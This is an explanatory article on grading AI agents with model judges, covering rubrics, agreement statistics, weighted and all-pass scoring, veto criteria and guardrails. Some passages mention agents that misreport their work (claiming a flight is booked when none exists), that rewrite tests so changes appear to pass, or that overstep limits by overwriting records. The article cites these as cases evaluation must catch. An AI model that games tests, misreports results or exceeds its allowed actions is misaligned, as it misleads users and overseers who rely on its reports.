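# Rubrics, Veto Criteria and Elo Ratings in Model-Judged Evaluation of AI Agents

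## The parts of a model-judged evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a web browser or a folder of files. Agents now produce legal memos, spreadsheets, slide decks and changes to software. Human experts can judge the results, but they are slow and expensive, and many judgments are needed. For example, GDP.pdf is a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in total. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, specifies in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that a model attempts every task five times, so scoring one model takes 6,375 separate verdicts.

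Benchmark developers hand much of the grading to a language model, called the judge. The judge can check an agent's work against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or compare two agents' work and pick the better one. Statistical models then convert many such comparisons into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

### What there is to grade

A finished run leaves a transcript, which records every message, tool call and result. It usually also leaves a submission, meaning the files or answer the agent hands in. The run may also change the agent's environment, for example by adding a row to a database, sending an email or editing a repository. These records and results can contradict each other. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript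 by saying the flight is booked. The customer needs a reservation to exist in the airline's database, and the agent can say this without having made one.

Ordinary code can check a final state. Artificial Analysis does this for AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office chores in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and similar products, where programs inspect the state of the apps afterwards without a judge. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses software tests, and an agent passes a task only if every test passes. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but someone must define the correct outcome in advance, which can go wrong even for flight bookings. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

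Exact matching works for a question with one correct answer, such as "What was the company's third-quarter revenue?", but nobody can write down the full correct answer for a legal memo. Metrics that count words shared with a reference text are little help, because two good memos on the same deal may have hardly a sentence in common, while a bad one may copy most of the reference and get the decisive clause wrong. A test can confirm that a slide deck opens and has twelve slides, but not that the chart on slide seven supports the recommendation on slide eight. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive, and a market scan has to meet a different standard from due diligence for an acquisition.

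The legal AI company Harvey built a benchmark from this kind of work. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes each task as an instruction, a client matter with the relevant documents, and a requirement to produce a work product for review. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, a deal memo, whose rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted across the documents. A person or a model has to check the memo against each criterion separately.

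Evaluating code can also require more than tests. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, measures whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept an agent's change. Passing tests doesn't show this, so the grading also uses a rubric and a judge. A scanner checks the transcript as well, and the attempt scores zero if it finds that the agent looked up the solution.

### The judge

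You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define a model judge as a function that maps the thing under evaluation and a supplied context to a verdict. It helps to split the context up, because its parts fail separately:

verdict = J(task, submission, criteria, evidence)

The task is the instruction the agent received. The submission is what the agent handed in, and the judge receives two submissions if it has to compare them. Evidence is anything else the judge can consult, such as the source documents or a reference answer. The verdict may be "met" or "not met" for one criterion, a mark out of ten, or a preference between two submissions, and it usually includes a written reason.

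J stands for a particular model with a particular prompt, and changing either makes a different judge. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run the GDP.pdf benchmark, which Surge AI created, on the same tasks. But they use different judges and feed in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable. J is also not strictly a function, because the same inputs can produce different verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 17 judges several times on the same items with the randomness setting at zero. On average, a single run matched the judge's majority verdict about 97% of the time on the easier of two benchmarks and 95% on the harder one.

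The evidence given to the judge is the easiest part to overlook. For its AA-Briefcase benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the task instructions, one rubric item and the submission, but never the source files. It instructs the judge not to fail an item merely because it cannot check a citation against the source. This is reasonable, since every citation would otherwise fail, but it lets a memo pass an item on citations even if it cites a real contract for a clause the contract does not contain. Extra evidence can change verdicts substantially. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out independently beforehand.

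A judge can score one submission at a time or compare two. Comparing is often easier, for human graders as well as models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose comparisons because they could not expect a large crowd to share one grading standard. Zheng and colleagues add that scores for single submissions may miss subtle differences and are likely to drift when the judge model changes. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents (10 agents make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225), and a preference doesn't show whether either submission is good. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button, probably for that second reason.

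The simplest judge reads the prompt and answers, but a judge may also gather evidence. You et al. contrast the simplest kind with an agentic judge, which works in a loop. It starts with the task and the submission, takes an action such as opening a file, rerunning a script or looking up a source, and uses the result to decide what to do next, until it is ready to give a verdict. Suppose an agent submits a spreadsheet with a profit forecast. A judge that only reads the spreadsheet may find the total plausible, while one with tools can recalculate it and discover that the formula skips a row. To count as agentic, a judge must include at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check. Several models that each repeat the same overall scoring and then vote do not qualify. Whether the extra work makes verdicts more accurate has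 to be tested, and the gains so far are uneven.

### Two memos from the same files

An invented case shows how these parts interact. A manufacturer wants to buy Larkfield, a small software company. The manufacturer's lawyers give agents A and B the same forty files, including customer contracts, a loan agreement and three years of accounts, and ask each for a due-diligence memo, a report on the risks of buying the company. The most important fact is that Larkfield's largest customer, which brings in 30% of revenue, may cancel its contract if the company changes hands.

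Memo A reports this clause, but it is plodding, overlooks a lapsed insurance policy, and gets Larkfield's net debt wrong. Memo B opens with a crisp summary and gets the insurance and the debt right, but it assures the buyer that the largest customer cannot leave before 2029.

On a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, A's memo meets eight and scores 0.8, while B's meets nine and scores 0.9, failing only the criterion about the largest customer. If that is a veto criterion, so that failing it cancels all other credit, B's score drops to zero and A's stays at 0.8. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that sees only the two memos may well prefer B's, which reads better and contains no visible mistake. An Elo rating describes the agents' performance over many tasks rather than the quality of either memo. If B's work wins about 60% of its comparisons with A's, B's Elo rating is about 70 points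 higher.

So the ranking of A and B depends on the scoring method, even when everyone applies it correctly. Harvey's rule would reject both memos, since it gives credit for a task only if the work meets every criterion. According to LawNext, the reasoning is that a deal memo catching eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because one missed issue could make the deal fail.

A judge that hasn't seen the contract cannot discover on its own that B is wrong about the customer. It can still fail B if the criterion reads "states that the largest customer may terminate on a change of control", because whoever wrote the rubric had read the contract and put the answer into the criterion. With a vaguer criterion, such as "analyses customer concentration risk accurately", the judge would have to guess whether B is right.

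### Agreement and chance

The usual way to find out whether a judge deserves trust is to have human experts grade the same work and count how often the two agree. The simplest count is percentage agreement, and it can mislead badly. Suppose a lawyer and a judge each apply ten criteria to ten memos, which gives 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer: met | 82 | 8 | 90 |
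| Lawyer: not met | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 verdicts. But each of them passes 90% of the criteria, and two graders who passed 90% at random, without reading a word, would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

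Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative below it. Here, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A judge that passed everything would agree with the lawyer on 90% of the criteria, but its kappa would be 0. If the lawyer and the judge had each passed half of the criteria, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

In real evaluations, judges can agree often but no more than chance would predict. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, two judges agreed on 87% of their verdicts about whether an attacked model had failed. Because both marked at least 90% of the cases as failures, the agreement expected by chance was 87.3%, and kappa was −0.053.

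The meaning of a low kappa is less settled. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.118 between model judges. In one category, percentage agreement was high because nearly every label was "False", and the paper treats the low kappa as evidence that the models disagreed about which items deserved a "True". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports similar scores. Some violations were so rare that a handful of disagreements pushed kappa to zero or below. After inspecting the judges' written reasoning, the researchers attributed the low scores largely to that rarity rather than to arbitrary guessing. Either explanation can be right in a given case, and kappa alone is not enough to tell which. The four counts used to calculate kappa are more informative. In the table above, the judge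 passed eight of the ten criteria that the lawyer failed, which a law firm would want to know before relying on the judge.

### The 2023 result on chat answers

The early case for model judges came from evaluating chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans and 50% expected by chance. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the crowd's non-tied choices 87% of the time.

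The commonly quoted agreement figures for MT-Bench leave out ties, which removes about a third of the votes and presumably the closest calls. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, against a chance level of 33%. Agreement rose from 70% when the two models being compared were well matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though the level of human agreement was not a high standard to meet.

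Newer judges do little better than GPT-4 on the same test. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models from early 2026, and found 79% to 85% agreement on non-tied items but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because with the chance level of one third that they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.78. Much of the difference is probably because the percentages leave out ties and the kappas apparently include them. If so, the best kappa corresponds to about 67% agreement, one point above GPT-4 in 2023. Judges may not have much room to improve on this test, because the human labellers agree with each other 63% of the time.

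This evidence comes from judging chat answers, not the work of agents. A chat answer runs to a few paragraphs, and the judge can see all of it, but the quality of the Larkfield memo depends on forty files that the judge may never open. The MT-Bench labels also record what people preferred, and a judge can share those preferences but still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Norman and colleagues, all run with the models' extended reasoning off or kept to a minimum, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same kappas on MT-Bench, 0.47 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct, they scored 0.28 and 0.88.

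## Grading agent work against a rubric

A rubric gives the judge narrower questions to answer one at a time. For example, the judge decides whether the Larkfield memo states that the largest customer may cancel its contract, rather than whether the memo is sound advice. Writing that item beforehand is harder, and it takes someone who has read the contract.

### Who writes the criteria

Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI had working professionals write the grading criteria for *GDP.pdf*. Each professional submitted a question from their own job, with the PDF it concerned, and several leading models tried to answer it. The researchers kept the question only if at least two models failed seriously, for example by missing the decisive evidence or inventing a claim. The professional then wrote the criteria. As a check, a reference answer had to pass the whole rubric, and a deliberately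 bad answer had to fail the criterion most important to the question.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, shows one of the resulting rubrics in full. It is for a question about which subtypes of Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective-tissue disorders, are linked to mutations in the TNXB gene, and what distinguishes them. Of the eleven criteria, one requires the name of the main subtype, four require common features such as easy bruising, and the last requires that the answer not present a related gene-deletion syndrome as a separate subtype.

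Models can draft the rubric if the expertise already exists in writing. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 58 tasks in which an agent reads a proposed change to a large open-source project, such as Linux or Kubernetes, and lists the proposal's flaws and how to fix them. The projects' maintainers had already debated the proposals in public, with an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers. Three models from different developers extracted candidate criteria from each discussion, and models then merged and cleaned up the lists. Graduate-level researchers checked all 1,709 criteria against the discussions and changed or removed 412.

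About one in four drafted criteria needed repair, even after an automated quality check. The models that drafted them had a fairly easy job, because they only had to turn the maintainers' opinions into yes-or-no statements. A model that also has to supply the expert opinion may do worse.

### Making a criterion checkable

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading with rubrics and borrows three rules from educational testing. A criterion should measure one thing, so "accurate and well written" should become two criteria. It should describe something observable. A judge can check whether a report cites three peer-reviewed sources, but has to form an opinion on whether it "demonstrates excellent research". And it should measure what the rubric's author cares about, not a stand-in such as length. Software can't enforce any of these rules, so the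 rubric's author has to apply them.

A criterion also has to contain the answer if the judge won't see the source, as with the Larkfield contract. GDP.pdf therefore specifies which formulations count as equivalent.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a sister benchmark, shows how much the wording of criteria matters. It contains 70 questions about spreadsheets and sorts their 791 criteria by form. One question asks which codes in a medical data set record that a patient is housebound. A completeness criterion requires all eight codes, and an exclusivity criterion allows no others, so an agent that lists every code in the workbook passes the first and fails the second. Other criteria are prohibitions, such as a ban on using amounts in pounds where the question calls for dollars, or conditionals, which apply only if the answer mentions a certain thing.

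An agent can meet most prohibitions and conditionals by saying nothing. By the counts that Garre and colleagues give for GDP.xlsx, an empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, so a benchmark that averaged over criteria would give it roughly a third of the marks. GDP.xlsx gives it no credit, because an answer must meet the whole rubric and every rubric contains at least one criterion that requires some content.

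### What the judge sees and returns

When Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, it gives the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, the question, the agent's answer and one criterion in each call. The judge doesn't receive the PDF or the name of the model that answered. In its own version, Surge AI also withholds the reference answer so that the judge doesn't penalize an answer for being worded differently from the reference.

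In its AA-Briefcase benchmark, Artificial Analysis tells the judge to fail an item if any required element is missing or materially wrong, and adds, "Do not award partial credit." Under Autorubric's default prompt, the judge should not let the submission's overall quality affect its verdict on a criterion, and should briefly explain the verdict, citing the submission. The judge can also return a third verdict, "cannot assess", if, for example, an attachment is missing or the text is garbled.

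Binary verdicts lose information, since a memo that gets the debt nearly right fails just like one that ignores it. Graded scales preserve that difference, but judges are less likely to get the exact grade right. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. With only one yes-or-no criterion, the topic may explain as much of the gap as the scale does.

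Sending one criterion per call keeps a good impression on one criterion from influencing the judge's grade on the next. It also makes grading expensive, because a full GDP.pdf run takes 6,375 calls per model, compared with 500 if the judge graded a whole rubric in each call.

Garre and colleagues chose the whole-rubric approach for GDP.xlsx. Their judge is an agent that receives the question and all the criteria in one session. It may open the workbook and run code to check a claim, but it may not complete the task itself or credit anything the answer doesn't contain. The largest files have more than 300,000 filled cells, so making the judge explore the file again for every criterion would be wasteful.

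### From verdicts to a score

With binary verdicts, let gᵢ be 1 if the submission meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. The weighted score out of 100 is

score = 100 × Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a partner at the law firm writes a new, shorter rubric for the two Larkfield memos:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States that the bank can demand repayment of the loan if Larkfield is sold | 30 | met | met |
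| 2. Reports that revenue growth has slowed | 25 | met | met |
| 3. States that the largest customer may cancel on a change of control | 20 | met | not met |
| 4. Notes the lapsed insurance policy | 15 | not met | met |
| 5. Recommends getting the largest customer's consent before the purchase | 10 | met | not met |
| Score | | 85 | 70 |

Memo B led by 0.9 to 0.8 on the earlier rubric of ten equal criteria. Memo A now leads by 85 to 70, although neither memo has changed. The third and fifth criteria depend on the same fact, so B loses 30 points for one mistake about the customer. The partner may well want this double penalty, but an author can also create one by accident when splitting a topic into small criteria.

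With equal weights, A would score 80 and B 60. The rubric's author wouldn't have to argue over what the weights should be, but the problem would remain, because the number of criteria on a topic would then determine its weight. In the Ehlers–Danlos rubric, four of the eleven criteria each give credit for one common feature of the syndrome, so more than a third of the marks go to a list of symptoms.

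"Cannot assess" verdicts also need a rule. By default, Autorubric leaves such criteria out and rescales the rest. If a damaged file made the insurance criterion impossible to judge for memo A, its score would rise from 85 to 100. The framework can instead count the criterion as failed or give partial credit. Either option is safer when an agent might benefit from submitting unreadable work.

Some rubrics subtract points for faults. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 conversations about health, does this with criteria that physicians wrote, so a reply can earn points for good advice and lose some for bad advice. Artificial Analysis runs it with GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusts the scores for the length of the reply. Rao and Callison-Burch give a general formula for rubrics that mix positive and negative weights. With W₊ for the sum of the positive weights alone,

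score = 100 × Σ wᵢgᵢ / W₊, limited to the range from 0 to 100

For a negative criterion, gᵢ = 1 means that the fault is present. Larkfield's net debt is wrong in memo A, so a criterion worth −20 for a wrong debt figure would lower A's score from 85 to 65 and put B, at 70, ahead. Another criterion worth −20, for falsely assuring the buyer that the customer cannot leave, would lower B's score to 50 and put A ahead again.

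Subtracting points for a fault has an advantage over awarding points for avoiding it, because an agent that gives no answer earns nothing. But good work elsewhere can still make up for a serious fault, unless the benchmark lets one failure cancel all credit. And since the score can't fall below zero, an agent already at zero loses no points for further mistakes.

### Flat lists and trees

In a flat list, a topic with many criteria can outweigh one with few. If the Larkfield rubric had eight legal criteria and two financial ones, all weighted equally, the legal criteria would make up 80% of the score. A tree avoids this by grouping the criteria into branches and weighting the branches first. With two equally weighted branches, each topic would make up half of the score, and one financial criterion would count as much as four legal ones.

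Hamblin and colleagues use such trees in SLR-Eval. Each criterion scores 1 if the agent's review satisfies it, −1 if the review contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Criteria and branches carry weights of 1, 2 or 3 relative to their neighbours, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. In one branch of a Kubernetes task, an agent that satisfies the first and third of three criteria, with weights 2, 1 and 3, scores

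(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.833

The same averaging repeats at each level up to the top of the tree. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, averaged 0.447 over all tasks, and 35.6% of the criteria were not satisfied by any agent.

The drawback is that nobody can see a criterion's real weight at a glance, because it depends on every branch above it. Someone must also decide how to group the criteria. In SLR-Eval, a model arranged the tree, three models voted on the weights, and researchers inspected the result. The models therefore influenced the scores before any agent began work.

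### All-pass and mean pass rates

A benchmark also has to combine scores across tasks. For N attempts, let mₐ be the number of criteria met in attempt a, and Kₐ the number of criteria in that task's rubric. If every task gets the same number of attempts, then

mean pass rate = (1/N) × Σ (mₐ / Kₐ)

all-pass rate = (number of attempts with mₐ = Kₐ) / N

An agent's mean pass rate and all-pass rate can differ widely. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks with ten criteria per task. The first misses one criterion on every task, and the second completes nine tasks perfectly but meets none of the criteria on the tenth. Both have a mean pass rate of 90%, but the all-pass rate is 0% for the first agent and 90% for the second. A client who wants memos that need no correction would prefer the second agent, while one who plans to check everything might prefer the first.

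Artificial Analysis reports both the mean pass rate and the all-pass rate for GDP.pdf and uses the all-pass rate as the headline figure. In its worked example, Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven Ehlers–Danlos criteria, missing one because it listed the gene-deletion syndrome as a separate subtype. That attempt counts as 90.9% in the mean pass rate and zero in the all-pass rate.

GDP.pdf has almost 13 criteria per task, so near misses like this are easy to produce. If an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about a quarter of the time. The highest all-pass rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 33.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Neon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

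The first two differ by one attempt out of 500. With only 100 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 4.7 percentage points, by the formula that Garre and colleagues apply to GDP.xlsx, so even GPT-6 Astra's five-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. Surge AI kept only questions that at least two leading models had failed, so a score of 33% does not mean that models can handle a third of professional questions about documents.

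Progress can also look faster in the all-pass rate than in the mean rubric score. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on instruction-following prompts with about seven criteria each, and tested it on 81 others. The mean rubric score rose four points, from 0.756 to 0.795. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, which raised the all-pass rate by 11 points.

An all-pass rate ignores weights. Memos A and B would both fail, and the partner's decision to give one criterion 30 points and another 10 would make no difference. An all-pass rate is also very sensitive to errors in the rubric. If one item is wrong, a correct answer can't pass the task, whereas a mean pass rate would drop by only a few points on that task.

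### Five grading methods compared

Whether it pays to break a rubric into pieces is an empirical question, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, took four sets of work that experts had already graded: school essays, chatbot responses to harmful requests, long answers about biology, and logs of agents ordering DNA through a supplier's software. They had five models grade the work by up to five methods:

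- Single rubric: the judge gets the whole rubric in one call and returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a persona for the judge.
- List of items: the judge checks one item per call, answers yes or no, and the program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm tunes their weights on synthetic examples.
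- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. For GPT-4.1, the errors were as follows (lower is better, and a dash marks a method that they did not use on that benchmark):

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
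|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (PERSUADE) | 13.4% | 13.1% | – | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 9.8% | 43.6% | – | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers (BioTAQ) | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | – | 12.2% |
| DNA orders (TwistDNA) | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | – | 18.8% |

Across five judges and four benchmarks, the single rubric had the lowest error or tied for it in 15 of 20 cases. It had the lowest error with every judge on harmful requests and with four of the five on DNA orders, where GPT-4.1's error of 3.8% is less than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. Metaprompting had the lowest error twice, each time by less than one percentage point. It did badly on harmful requests. Four of the five judges had almost identical errors of about 44%, so the rewritten rubric probably pushed them towards the same score whatever the response contained.

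Checking rubric items one at a time produced lower error than grading with the whole rubric in three cases, all on biology and all with the smaller judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. This explanation is plausible, although the biology set has only 48 answers and most of the differences on it are within the margin of error.

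The study's headline result, that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, reflects a better judge rather than a better method, because the baselines were weaker judge models given the same single-rubric prompts. The table above is the fairer test of the methods. All five judges are now old, and none used extended reasoning. A current judge may handle a long rubric in one call more easily than GPT-4o mini did, which would further favour the simple method, but the study did not test this.

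### What Autorubric's safeguards add

By default, Autorubric makes one call per criterion, the opposite of RAND's winner, and shuffles the answer options on graded scales so that the judge can't simply favour the first. It can also show the judge a few graded examples or take a vote over several judges.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of some of these additions. On students' answers to chemistry exam questions, five graded examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and introduced 32 new errors. A much older and smaller model, trained on this task by earlier researchers, reached 86.8%, so when plenty of graded work is available, a trained model can do better than a general-purpose judge with a good prompt.

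On the chatbot conversations, the choice of judge mattered far more than the safeguards. With the default settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels exactly, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Removing the safeguards lowered the three judges' accuracy by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points, respectively. Taking the majority of several answers from the same judge raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's. These figures come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

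The absolute score also depends on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch graded reports from OpenAI's research agent on 65 questions about AI research, and the average was 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked the three agents tested in the same order. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge, even when the rubric is public and every criterion is binary.

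### What the author did not foresee

Memo A's wrong figure for net debt doesn't lower its score on the partner's five-item rubric, because none of the items covers that figure. Good work can also go uncredited. If memo A had also reported that Larkfield doesn't own the rights to its software, which could stop the purchase, its score would still be 85. Agents get credit only for what the rubric's author foresaw. This limitation is most serious for open-ended work, where a strong agent may notice things that the author missed.

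Hamblin and colleagues accept part of the objection. An agent reviewing a software proposal may find a real flaw that no maintainer raised, but they can't reliably tell it from a false alarm, so they give such points neither credit nor penalty. This means real discoveries go unrewarded, and SLR-Eval scores measure how far an agent reproduces the maintainers' judgment. An agent can also pad its review with weak suggestions without losing points, as long as they contradict nothing in the rubric. The penalty for contradictions limits this, and it lowered the score of Grok 4.6 at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223.

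Rubric writers can also anticipate more of what agents will do. Professionals wrote the criteria for GDP.pdf after models had attempted the questions, so they could include mistakes that models actually make. SLR-Eval draws on long discussions among many reviewers, who together notice more than one author would. Newer agents may still make new mistakes or find answers that none of the reviewers considered.

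Exclusivity criteria also catch errors that nobody predicted. For example, an answer with any wrong code fails the criterion "Lists only the eight correct codes." This works when the correct answer is a closed set and the rubric's author has listed it correctly. If the author overlooked a ninth correct code, a more complete answer that includes it will fail.

For a memo, the nearest equivalent is a general criterion, such as "contains no statement that the source files contradict". It would catch A's debt figure and B's false assurance without mentioning either. But the judge would need all forty files and would have to find the errors itself, which a detailed rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

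## Veto criteria that override the score

In a weighted sum, good work on any criterion can make up for failure on any other. Suppose memo A's wrong figure for Larkfield's net debt was invented and appears in none of the forty files. The partner could add the criterion "contains no invented figures" to the rubric, with a weight of 10. Memo A would then earn 85 of 110 points (77%) and memo B 80 (73%). Memo A would still be ahead, although a buyer who relied on it could pay the wrong price for the company.

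A veto criterion prevents this. With S for the weighted score,

score = 0 if the submission fails any veto criterion, and S otherwise

If the partner keeps the original five items and makes the ban on invented figures a veto, memo A's score falls from 85 to 0 and memo B's stays at 70, so memo B ranks above memo A.

A very large weight can't always replace a veto. A criterion needs more than half of the total weight to rank every submission with a fatal error below every submission without one, and only one criterion in a rubric can have that much. A deduction as large as all the positive weights combined would work, because the score can't fall below zero, but it would be equivalent to a veto.

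The rubric's author still has to decide which errors trigger a veto. Memo B keeps its 70 points because the partner's veto covers only invented figures. A veto on any statement that contradicts the files would also cover memo B's false assurance about the largest customer, so both memos would score zero.

### Mandatory criteria and blockers

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) presents 223 professional tasks, most from real incidents, in which the obvious reading of the situation leads to the wrong analysis. In one, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who is technically strong but destructive to the team. The engineer is the only owner of three critical systems and once sued a former employer for wrongful termination.

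A conventional plan would include goals such as taking part in code reviews. If the engineer later sued, they could argue that colleagues had refused to cooperate, and the manager couldn't disprove it. One mandatory criterion therefore requires goals the engineer can meet alone, and another rules out feedback from colleagues. Every leading model in Maloo's tests wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

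Each task has three tiers of criteria, normally with five in each: mandatory, good-to-have and ideal. With g and i for the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that a submission meets,

score = 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion, and 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i otherwise

A submission that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the five good-to-have ones and two of the five ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. If it failed one mandatory criterion, it would score 0. No submission can score between 0 and 0.40.

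About three quarters of the tasks have at least one mandatory criterion that requires the response to avoid a particular wrong answer. An empty response could meet such a criterion but would still fail the task, because Maloo reserves one mandatory criterion per task for plain facts from the files.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) let the software's maintainers choose the vetoes. A maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from accepting the change. Other criteria, such as points of style, are non-blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it meets.

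One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a helper function that prints warnings to standard error and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, these messages will be split. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero.

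The zero is defensible if the question is whether the maintainer would accept the change as it stands. But a reviewer would probably ask for a small fix, and the zero gives this change the same score as one that doesn't work at all. At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

### Caps and guardrails

A fatal error doesn't have to cost everything. ExpertCrowd-SWE is a set of 100 programming tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they know well. Its developers, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, distinguish gates, which reduce the score to zero, from blockers, which only cap it. (A "blocker" in FrontierCode would therefore be a "gate" here.) With S for the weighted sum of the criteria and κ for the task's cap, which might be 0.60,

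- if any gate fails, score = 0;
- if all gates pass but a blocker fails, score = the smaller of S and κ;
- otherwise, score = S.

If the ban on invented figures were a blocker with a cap of 0.60, memo A would score 60 and memo B 70. The order would reverse, as with a full veto, but memo A's score would still show that much of the work was sound. But if memo B had scored 50, memo A would win despite the invented figure. A cap also has no effect on submissions that already score below it, so one with S = 0.45 scores 0.45 whether or not it fails a blocker.

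Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates in 14 tasks, for conditions that a maintainer would insist on whatever the other merits of the work. Typical gates require that the project's own tests still pass and that the agent hasn't edited them. The second gate is needed because an agent that rewrites the tests can make almost any change appear to work.

AutomationBench-AA, the set of 657 office chores in simulated apps, has vetoes that need no judge. Artificial Analysis sorts the checks for each task into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. If the agent breaks any guardrail, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completes. Suppose an agent has to issue a refund, update the customer's record and send a confirmation, without changing any other customer's record. It scores 67% if it only forgets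 the confirmation, but zero if it does all three and also overwrites a second customer's address.

An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails, but it also completes no objectives. Checking guardrails with a program helps because model judges can miss forbidden database writes, as the next section describes.

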